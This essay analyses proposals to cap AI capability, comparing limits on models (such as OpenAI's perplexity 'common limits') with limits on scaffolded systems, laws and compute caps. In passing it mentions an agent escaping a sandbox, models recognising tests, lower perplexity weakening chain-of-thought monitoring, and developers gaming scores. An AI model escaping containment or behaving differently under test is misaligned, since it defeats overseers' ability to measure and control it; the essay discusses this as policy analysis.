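The crowd played far above the level of most of its members. Against Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850, the standard rating formula gives a player rated 2,400, the level of an international master, an expected score of only 7%, and most of the voters were much weaker than that. Despite this gain, the crowd did not exceed a ceiling set at Kasparov's level.

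One game is little evidence, though, and the crowd had expert help. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was already among the strongest players in the United States, analysed the game in depth and organised much of the others' work, and the voters followed her advice for most of the game. Grandmasters and chess programs also contributed. Kasparov later admitted that he had been reading the forum. The result is better evidence that good coordination and plenty of time can improve strong analysis than that a large number of players can.

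### How copies differ from colleagues

In some ways, comparisons with people understate what AI populations could do. Human organisations are slow. *Superintelligence 5* notes that when someone steals chewing gum from a large shop, the company responds no faster than the employee at the door, because it did its collective planning months or years earlier. Employees also have their own careers to think about, while copies of a model can share a goal, although that does not guarantee that they cooperate well. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that an AI chief executive might speak to every worker directly and so need fewer layers of management.

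That advantage has limits too. If 100,000 agents each sent the chief executive a 500-token report, the reports would total 50 million tokens, 250 times what fits in a 200,000-token prompt. Other agents would have to summarise them, which would bring back layers of management and the risk of losing something important. The chief executive could use many copies of itself to read everything, but those copies would have to agree on what mattered.

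Comparing AI populations to groups of people overstates what the AIs can do when a group's success depends on its members being different. Scientists who trained in different places have different habits and knowledge, so one may notice an assumption that the others share. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so they lack a member who would notice. Mixing models from several companies helps only partly. Giving the copies different instructions or documents can change what they pay attention to, but it can't guarantee that any of them will come up with an idea the group is missing.

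*From AGI to ASI* makes a related distinction between doing many things at once and dividing work among specialists. Human groups benefit from both, but today's AI groups benefit mostly from the first, because their specialists are often one general model with different prompts. The paper leaves open how far nearly identical models can gain from working together. A population of copies might therefore get through an enormous amount of known kinds of work, but it may lack the variety that comparisons with the whole of human science assume.

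### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that general intelligence could arise from a large collection of AI services, none of which is generally intelligent. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on the idea, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. A system that translates a document fits this definition, but an agent that pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely does not.

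Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles. The system describes each task and each service as a long list of numbers, chosen so that similar tasks have similar lists. When a request arrives, the system searches for the services whose lists are closest to the request's. This kind of search was already practical in 2018, when one algorithm could find 100 near matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds. If no existing service covers the request, other services train a new one that does.

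The collection is general because one of its services is to develop new services. In Drexler's account, AI takes over more and more AI research, so the collection improves without any single agent rewriting itself. People would still choose goals and guide the development of applications. Drexler expects this to be safer than building one general agent because each service has a narrow purpose and developers can test it before use. But he warns that the same capabilities could help criminals or make it easier to build dangerous agents.

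CAIS is a good argument that a system can be general when none of its parts is. It is weaker evidence that human-level parts make a superhuman whole, because Drexler's services don't have to stay at human level. He uses translation as an example of a service that could itself be superintelligent. A cap on each separate skill would rule out that service, but a cap only on general ability might allow every service, however far it surpassed people at its own task.

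AI companies now usually train one large general model and adapt it with further training, prompts and tools. Many readers took a different picture from Drexler, in which developers train a separate system for each task. The parts of today's systems are therefore more alike and much more general than that picture suggests.

Whether a collection of specialists counts as intelligent is partly a matter of definition. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of experts would be general intelligence even without a single organising principle, because human intelligence is also mostly brittle expertise in particular fields. The paper responds to researchers who reserve the word "intelligence" for systems that compress what they know into a few general ideas and reason by analogy. For a cap meant to prevent harm, what the collection can do matters more than whether it is called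 intelligent.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the agents that companies already deploy. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do any task that people routinely do, and their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that it may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. Unlike a planned system of services, such a network could form without anyone intending it.

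Their argument is mainly economic. The strongest models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough, and developers specialise to meet that demand. For general ability to emerge from these agents, several conditions have to hold:

- The agents need complementary skills, which can come from different models, tools or scaffolds. A scaffold built for one field often makes an agent worse at others, so it also encourages specialisation.
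- They have to be able to find one another and exchange work. Shared standards help, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents.
- Connecting them has to be cheap. Firms that adopted electricity and computers often saw little benefit until they had reorganised, and agents may spread slowly for the same reason.
- Something has to match tasks to agents. This could be a central orchestrator, a market, or agents that ask one another for help.

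The change could be gradual, as the network acquires one skill after another. It could also be sudden, if someone introduces a better orchestrator that helps the existing agents work together more effectively. In that case, the agents themselves would not have changed, so retesting them individually would not reveal the change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information.

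The network might also include people. Agents could hire a person for laboratory work or expert advice while setting the goals and coordinating the work themselves. Tomašev and colleagues count such a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, because a network with enough people in it can obviously do whatever people can do.

The hypothesis has some weaknesses. The standards that let agents find one another also let a single general agent use the same tools, which reduces the need for a network. Dividing work among agents has lowered scores in many controlled comparisons, and a spontaneous network would probably coordinate less well than a team that researchers designed. A network that could match humans across the full range of tasks would still have a human level of ability, though a very broad one. To become superhuman, it would also need speed, numbers, or search methods that find what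 its members can't find alone.

A cap on models might still make such networks more likely, because companies could no longer wait for a stronger model to do the job by itself. The cap would encourage better scaffolds for the same reason.

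## Whether a cap should bind the model or the deployed system

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a cap that would apply mainly to models. On 22 November, Pachocki called for "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor what AI does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin, they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and they call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

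A perplexity limit would leave scaffolds, tools and teams of agents unrestricted. That might be acceptable if the model matters far more than anything people add to it. Much of the debate since November has been about how much progress such a limit would miss.

### What a perplexity limit measures

A perplexity score comes from text that the network has not seen before. At each point in the text, the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. Examiners look up the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all n tokens:

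log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

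In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, the LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. Developers can predict fairly well how a network's perplexity will fall, but not which skills it will have at a given perplexity, so it is hard to translate a ceiling such as "no better than a skilled human" into a perplexity.

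Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the network for solving problems, writing working code and being a good assistant. Scaffolds, tools and extra copies come after that. A thousand copies of a mathematics model with a proof checker therefore have the same perplexity as one copy with no tools, so a limit on perplexity would apply equally to both.

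Pachocki recognises that pretraining perplexity takes no account of advances outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among four challenges he names. The other three are that scores are hard to compare between companies, that they do not correspond to tests developers can act on, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

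The problem of comparing companies is probably the easiest to fix. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two networks predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,000 for both. If one network splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.63. The second seems to have already passed Pachocki's range, although it predicts the text no better. Examiners could divide by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI employees replied that this kind of adjustment is not hard.

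### Progress outside pretraining

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and called perplexity an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises these drawbacks in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

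Perplexity does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, which is its most important drawback here. Kaplan compares four OpenAI models on a composite index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss compared with GPT-4o | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower, meaning better prediction | 137 |

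A limit set below GPT-4.5 but above the others would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, they could probably still have built GPT-5.2. Since GPT-5.3, however, OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly again, so a limit today would prevent more progress than one set in 2023 would have.

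Companies could also make their scores look worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and some changes would be hard to classify as tricks or legitimate design choices. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a network to predict several tokens at once, and this might worsen its ordinary perplexity. Kaplan thinks a company could avoid the limit this way while giving up almost nothing. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most other measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score.

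Kaplan also worries that if only pretraining is limited, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap on finished models would similarly lead developers to put more work into scaffolds and into running more copies.

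Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closer to a measurement of a deployed system than of a model, because it depends on how many copies a company runs, what tools they have and how the company divides the work.

He also suggests pairing these measures with a rule Amodei proposed on how models are used. As Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This rule restricts one way the company can use the model without limiting what the model can do.

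Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, although they prefer other ways of slowing development. They think today's pretrained networks may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter AI without breaking the limit. They also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods that went unused while the limit was in force. A company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. But they see these as reasons to add further limits rather than reject this one, because a partial limit would still slow development. This argument is persuasive as long as governments and companies do not treat the partial limit as sufficient.

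### How fast models improve at a fixed perplexity

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. He took 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one, he measured the log-perplexity of the pretrained network and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. He then fitted the equation

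score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date,

where c is the improvement per year among models with the same perplexity.

The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate of c is 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Models at a fixed perplexity therefore improved about 52% as fast as the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code or other text. He concludes that, if the estimate carries over to closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

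He is not confident that it carries over, and there is some reason to think closed models can improve faster. OpenAI released o3 about 11 months after GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher in Kaplan's comparison. If Kaplan's index and Ivanov's are comparable, OpenAI gained in under a year what open models at a fixed perplexity would take more than three years to gain. Much of that gain came from the invention of reasoning models, and an advance like that may not happen again. But Ivanov's estimate leaves out the invention's effect because his data begin after it. A limit on pretraining would also give companies a strong reason to look for another such advance.

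The 52% figure mainly measures what happens in later training. We can learn little from it about scaffolds, because Ivanov compared finished models rather than the systems people build from them. Tools, retrieval, checkers and teams could bring further gains. We can't simply add those gains to the 52%, though, because developers often train models to do what a scaffold used to do, so the scores of newer models will already include some of them.

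A cap on finished models would address most of the objections so far. Examiners would test each model after reinforcement learning, so o3 would get no advantage over GPT-4.5, and making perplexity look worse would not help a developer stay under the cap. This is the strongest version of a model-level cap, and the rest of this section compares it with a cap on systems.

### The case for capping models

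Model-level caps are attractive partly because few organisations can train the strongest models, a point Goemans and colleagues accept even though they argue against relying on models alone. Leading training runs cost so much that a small number of companies do most of the development. A regulator would therefore have only a few developers to watch, whereas anyone with access to a model can build a scaffold.

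It is less clear how long this will last. 凤凰网, citing Kaplan's article, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing, more organisations will be able to reach a given cap.

A model is also easier to test than a system, because its weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. Popular scaffolds get new versions several times a day, and a user can connect another tool in minutes. A regulator could record which weights passed a test and later check that a company was still using them. However, the same weights can score differently in different scaffolds. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score at medium effort depended almost entirely on which scaffold the examiners chose.

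The most important argument is that the base model limits everything people build from it. Pachocki holds that new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. Several results at least partly support him. No team built from GPT-4o matched GPT-5 in the comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues, and mature coding scaffolds usually differ by only a few points. If the base model were this limiting on every task, a cap on models would also cap systems, at a slightly higher level.

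The argument that capping a model also caps the systems built from it doesn't hold for every task. AlphaEvolve broke mathematical records using models well below expert level, because a program could test each attempt, and MAKER completed a million steps using a model that could not complete a thousand on its own. The argument is strongest for work that is hard to divide and check, such as business strategy, and weakest for mathematics, programming and finding flaws in software. This weakens the case for a model-level cap, because sophisticated cyberattacks and automated AI research rely on these skills and are two of the capabilities that people most want to limit.

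Timing is another reason to apply the cap to the model. A company can withhold a model that fails its test, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. Some dangers also arise before a model has any users. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. A rule that covered only products sold to customers would not have applied to that agent, so a system-level cap would have to include systems that developers run internally.

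Limiting the base model could also improve safety without reducing a system's total capability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (LessWrong user draganover, 2026) collects evidence that networks with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. Developers rely heavily on reading that reasoning to monitor models, so better pretraining makes monitoring harder. Most scaffolds, by contrast, pass text between model calls, and people can read that text. Of two equally capable systems, the one with a weaker model and a more elaborate scaffold may therefore be easier to monitor.

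On this view, a cap that pushed developers from pretraining towards scaffolds would make AI safer even if total capability kept rising. The advantage shrinks as systems grow, because their agents send more messages than people can read. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. At that scale, developers would have to use other models as monitors, and those might miss the same things as the models they monitor.

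### The case against stopping at the model

Goemans and colleagues make the fullest case that rules for models are not enough. They discuss AI rules in general, most of which require developers to test for and reduce particular dangers, but much of their argument applies to a capability cap. They say rules based on testing a model can fail in three ways: the developer may miss some of the model's abilities, may find a danger it can't remove, or may face much worse consequences than before from each ability it misses. They concentrate on the first, which is also the main problem for a cap, because a company can't enforce a limit on abilities its tests don't reveal.

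Their taxonomy sorts the abilities that tests can miss by source, which is useful for thinking about caps because different people control different sources.

| Source of the gain | Example | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inference:** more computing when the model runs | DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens | Anyone who can pay for the computing |
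| **Systems:** scaffolds, tools, teams and fine-tuning for a narrow use | Several outside groups have built systems that find software flaws automatically | Anyone with the skill to build one or a copy of the design |
| **Assets:** restricted data, expertise or equipment | A model used with classified designs or undisclosed software flaws | A few governments and organisations |

Until recently, language models gained little from extra computing at inference. Reinforcement learning then taught newer models to reason at length, and they improve much more when they have time to do so. Goemans and colleagues worry that this narrows the gap between the strongest closed models and the open models just behind them. A company can refuse dangerous requests to its closed model but can't stop someone from running a slightly weaker open model for longer.

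Two models with the same score may not be equally safe to permit under a cap, because one may already be near its best performance while the other may keep improving as its budget grows. Examiners would need to test each model at several budgets, and would still have to guess how it performs beyond the largest budget they could test.

Developers can achieve systems gains by building a scaffold, which takes skill but little computing compared with training a leading model. Goemans and colleagues expect these gains to become harder for developers to anticipate as models improve, because a better model can support more kinds of system.

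**Assets** are the hardest to measure, since the people who test models usually do not have them. Goemans and colleagues cite work in which specialised data gave the same improvement in performance as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute, but this does not show that classified data would have a comparable effect. However, few organisations hold such assets, so a regulator could deal with each organisation individually instead of lowering the cap for everyone.

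These gains often occur together. An agent that attacks computer networks might use a scaffold to recognise weaknesses and a large computing budget to search many systems and try many attacks. Goemans and colleagues also expect new sources of improvement. Robots would let models act in the physical world, and models that keep learning could change after passing a test. Large groups of interacting systems might show abilities or failures that nobody could predict from a single model, such as a chain of bad trades among financial agents.

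Continual learning would be especially awkward for a model-level cap. Testing works because the weights stay fixed, so a model that updated its weights every day would need either a new test every day or some limit on how far it could change between tests. This is mostly hypothetical at present.

Goemans and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the base model may remain the main constraint on performance. They do not dispute that rules for models will remain useful, and want to add to them. But as gains from other sources grow, they say, each additional rule for models may achieve less than a rule elsewhere. The second objection is that rules for systems may be impractical or impossible to enforce. They agree that some obstacles may prove insurmountable, but want researchers to find out soon which ones are.

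The first answer is convincing because it requires only that scaffolds sometimes matter a lot, not that they matter more than models. The second is weaker as an argument for any particular cap. An unenforceable cap on systems could be worse than an incomplete cap on models, particularly if companies agreed to the system cap in exchange for looser limits on training. Most of the group also work at Google DeepMind, and a company that trains models would benefit if some of the responsibility moved to the people who build systems from them. That is a reason for caution about their proposal to share the burden, though not about their examples.

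### When every part passes its test

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model, because the harm depends on how someone uses it. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. A model asked to write it has no information about what the link leads to, so it cannot detect the crime, and developers could make it refuse every phishing email only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that protection has to come mostly from outside the model, such as from email filters and browsers that warn about harmful sites.

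This is a strong argument against expecting models to judge their users' intentions. It is less relevant to capability caps, which limit what a model can do whatever the user intends. A model that could not design a pathogen would be safer in that respect in every setting. The more useful lesson for caps is that capability also depends on context, since the same model can do more with a good checker or a search engine than without one. People can also misuse models in combination even when examiners have judged each one safe by itself.

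*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, September 2026), from the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory, proves a similar point about groups of agents. Every agent in a system can pass its own check on every decision while the system as a whole breaks a rule.

In their proof, agents decide who gets a loan. There are two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy, but the bank has less information about the second group, perhaps because they have borrowed less in the past. Each agent is cautious, so it lowers an applicant's score when it is less certain:

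score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty,

where λ is how cautious the agent is. It approves everyone whose score is above a threshold. The check on each agent requires it to treat two applicants with the same score in the same way, and every agent does.

Suppose creditworthiness in both groups averages 650 points with a standard deviation of 50, and the threshold is 620. The agents subtract 10 points for uncertainty in the first group and 40 in the second, so applicants need a creditworthiness of 630 in the first group and 660 in the second. If we ignore random errors in the estimates and assume that creditworthiness follows a bell curve, the agents approve about 66% of the first group and 42% of the second. This breaks a rule that approval rates must be within 10 percentage points of each other, although no agent has failed its check.

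De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues rightly call the result "deliberately modest". The failure in this example comes from checking consistency when the rule is about approval rates. A bank with only one such agent would have the same problem, so agents working together do not cause it. A bank could detect it by testing a single agent's approval rates.

A capability cap can fail even when examiners test each part for the right property. Three models with independent errors can each stay within a 75% cap on accuracy but exceed it together by majority vote. This is better evidence about caps than the lending example, because here the excess comes from combining the models.

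The paper's other categories of failure are closer to this, including one that involves permissions. A bank might let one agent read customer records and let another send emails to people outside the bank. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the agents to send customer records to anyone. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem, nor would measuring how capable they are.

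De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues are less optimistic about checking whole systems in advance. They cite a proof about group decisions made in several steps. It shows that checking whether such a process can produce an outcome for which no single agent is responsible belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve in general. They conclude that banks also need to monitor systems while they run and be able to intervene. A system-level cap would have the same difficulty, because examiners could test only a small share of the ways a large system might behave.

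### A lower cap with a margin

Regulators could compromise by capping models low enough to leave room for later gains. If they want no system to score above 80 on some test and expect scaffolds to add up to 10 points, they can limit models to 70. This keeps the practical advantages of a model-level cap, because examiners still test only a few models and do so before release.

The margin is hard to choose because measured gains range from almost nothing to tens of points, depending on the task, the model and how good the original scaffold was. Suppose the cap is 80 and a scaffold adds 5 points to a model that scores 45, so examiners set a margin of 5 and allow models that score up to 75. A stronger model that scores 60 would be allowed, but if the same scaffold adds 30 points to it, the resulting system scores 90. Examiners would have to measure gains on models close to the cap, and until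 someone builds such models, they can only extrapolate.

A margin large enough to cover the biggest gains would give up one of the main advantages of capping models, which is that regulators have only a few developers to watch. Suppose regulators express the cap in training compute, and want no system to be more capable than an unaided model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Davidson and colleagues found that some techniques were worth more than a twentyfold increase in training compute, and allowing for a twentyfold gain would lower the limit for models to 5 × 10²⁴. To allow for the thousandfold gain that Goemans and colleagues cite, the limit would have to be 10²³, about enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. Models of that size are common, and many organisations can train one.

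The margin would also shrink over time. Under a perplexity limit, a 10-point margin would be gone in about 17 months at Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year, even if scaffolds did not improve. A cap on finished models would last longer because later training could not raise the score of a model that had already passed. But scaffolds and tools would keep improving, so regulators would still have to retest old models periodically and might have to withdraw approval from some. They could do that with a model that a company runs on its own computers but not with one whose weights are public, so open models would need a larger margin.

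Two changes would make the compromise more workable. Regulators could set large margins for mathematics, programming and cyberattacks, where programs can easily check answers, and small ones for work such as negotiation. They could also have examiners test each model with the best scaffold available instead of a basic one. On ARC-AGI-3, much of the apparent gain arose because the basic scaffold used for comparison discarded the model's own work. With better tests, the margin would only have to cover improvements that nobody had yet thought of or that examiners lacked the resources to try.

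An examiner who tests a model with a scaffold is already testing a composite system, even though the limit still applies to the model. In practice, the two kinds of cap then differ mainly in who has to comply: the developer before release, or whoever runs the system afterwards. It makes sense to put the limit on the developer when anyone can build the scaffold cheaply, because a regulator can't watch every user.

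For very large systems, a limit on the operator is more realistic than a larger margin on every model. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices, so examiners could not routinely test a model at that scale on hundreds of problems, and a margin that allowed for 10,000 agents would mostly be a guess. Very few organisations can afford to run so many agents at once, so the argument that a regulator has only a few companies to watch applies to the largest systems as well as to the training of models.

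## How a cap on whole systems could be defined

A cap that applies to whoever runs a large system needs an exact definition of the system, a test for it and someone to enforce the result. No law in force caps capability this way, but several treat models and systems differently, and a bill in the US Congress would ban systems above a certain level.

### What existing laws regulate

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, defines models and systems separately. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the Act applies to agents. The Act defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many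 applications. The European Commission regards an agent as a system because it contains such a model and usually has an interface.

The Act sets different duties for models and systems. A developer has extra duties for a model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act estimates these capabilities mainly from training compute. The strictest duties for a system depend mostly on its intended use, such as in education or the courts. A company that runs a thousand copies of a model to prove theorems has built a system, but proving theorems is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Running ten thousand copies would add no duties, even if the system could do much more, because its intended use would be the same.

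The Act's Code of Practice comes closer to calling for tests of composite systems. It is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models must test them in ways that bring out what the models can do in practice, including inside larger systems with tools or scaffolds. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, developers add a safety margin for uncertainty, future improvements and the limits of their tests.

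California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a different trigger. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that both laws place their heaviest duties on large developers, whatever the risk of a particular product. SB 53 applies to companies that train "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover a large company that only runs somebody else's model. Both laws require safety plans and incident reports, but neither limits capability.

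Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would limit whole systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, lists two traits it would prohibit in a system. One is matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and the other is being able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first trait also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level, so a product below the level could be illegal if a common scaffold would raise it that far. The summary does not define "easily".

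Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would also require federal approval to deploy an advanced system, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The objection is fair for the first trait, since today's leading models match people on a broad range of tasks. But it is about where the bill sets the limit, and Congress could raise the limit and still apply it to systems.

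Gardhouse and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the European approach, which is that the AI Act regulates "artifacts", meaning models and systems whose risks lawmakers assume they can identify in advance and trace to particular companies. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which can all change after a company sells it. Their example is an office vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run. A later version, with better models and a second agent as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*.

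That example is more about reliability than capability, but it is a problem for a cap too, because a score from one setting may not hold in another. A cap can account for the rest of the system in at least five ways.

### Testing the model in a reference scaffold

Under this rule, a developer may release a model only if

score(M, h, b) + m ≤ L.

Here M is the model, h is a reference scaffold that the examiner publishes, b is the budget of tools, copies and computing allowed in the test, m is a safety margin, and L is the cap. This is close to what is already in the Code of Practice, except that a fixed limit replaces the judgement about acceptable risk.

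A developer could evade the rule by building a model that works badly in the reference scaffold, h, and well in the developer's own product. This can even happen by accident, as with OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3. The test should therefore use several scaffolds, including the developer's own, and count the highest score. Suppose the cap is 80 and a margin of 5 is added to the score. A model that scores 68 in the reference scaffold and 78 in the developer's would pass with 73 if only the first were tested, but fails with 83 when both are. Even an honest developer may get a score that is too low, because models often recognise when they are being tested, according to research that Gardhouse and colleagues cite.

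The examiner also has to choose the margin, m. Goemans and colleagues think gains from extra computing are the easiest to forecast, because they tend to follow regular trends. Suppose a model scores 50 with a basic computing budget, 56 with ten times as much and 62 with a hundred times as much. If each further tenfold increase also adds 6 points, a user with a thousand times the largest tested budget would reach 80, so the examiner needs a margin of 18 points above the score from the largest test. Scaffold gains do not follow such a trend. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques and retest their models when one appears.

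As with any cap on models, a regulator can withdraw approval later only if the weights are not public.

### Testing each system in use

A regulator could instead test the whole system that customers use. An operator could run a system only if it scored at most L with its real scaffold, tools and largest permitted budget, and would have to resubmit the system after any material change.

"Material change" is the hardest term to define. A workable definition would always count new weights, a new tool or checker, a new way of combining answers, or a doubling of the number of agents or the computing budget. Any other change would count if it raised the score on a short screening test by more than, say, 5 points.

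The screening test would need hundreds of questions to detect small gains. If a system gets about half the questions right and each version answers 100 different questions, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test could not reliably detect a real gain of 5 points. With about 800 questions per version, that gain would equal two standard errors. The examiner should also compare each version with the last one that passed the full test. Otherwise an operator could gain 20 points through ten changes worth 2 points each, none of which triggers a new full test.

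European law has a precedent for this kind of rule. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an amendment under which, if a company changes a system's purpose and this makes the system high-risk, the company takes on the provider's legal duties. The original provider must then supply documents, disclose known limitations and give technical access, unless it has clearly said that nobody should adapt the system for such uses. A similar rule for capability would make whoever adds a powerful scaffold responsible for the resulting system.

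An operator could still avoid the test by selling the parts separately. A company might offer a proof-writing service and a proof-checking service, each within the cap, and leave customers to connect them with a few lines of code.

There are also far more systems than models. Goemans and colleagues would limit such duties to systems significantly more capable than their base models, such as some coding assistants. That would exclude most products, but they admit that finding the relevant providers would be hard. A regulator would need a way to know a system's capability before deciding whether to test it.

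### Limiting computation, copies and time

A resource cap limits a system's total operations, operations per second, number of copies or running time, rather than its capability. These resources are easier to measure than capability, and a developer cannot get around the limit by making the system look less capable.

Aguirre proposes the most developed cap on whole systems. It would limit the total computation used to produce any AI output to 10²⁷ operations. This is broader than an ordinary cap on training, because it counts the training of every network that contributed to the output as well as the computing used to generate it. A second limit would prevent any system from running faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies would have to report models above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ operations per second.

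The speed limit is high enough to allow a million human-level copies, if each needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, as Karnofsky assumed. A company running a thousand copies would use 0.1% of the limit and would not have to report its speed.

It would probably also have allowed the Navier–Stokes run. OpenAI's agents wrote about 410,000 tokens a second. If the model had a trillion parameters, it would have used two trillion operations per token, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Even if reading prompts multiplied this by a hundred, the run would have stayed within the limit. The limit on total operations might have stopped the run, but only if training the model had already used nearly the whole allowance. Aguirre set his limits to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and a regulator who wanted to keep systems at the level of a skilled human would need much lower ones.

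Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips. A chip could require a licence that runs out after a certain amount of computing, so a regulator could switch off a system by not renewing the licence. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. A regulator could check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away.

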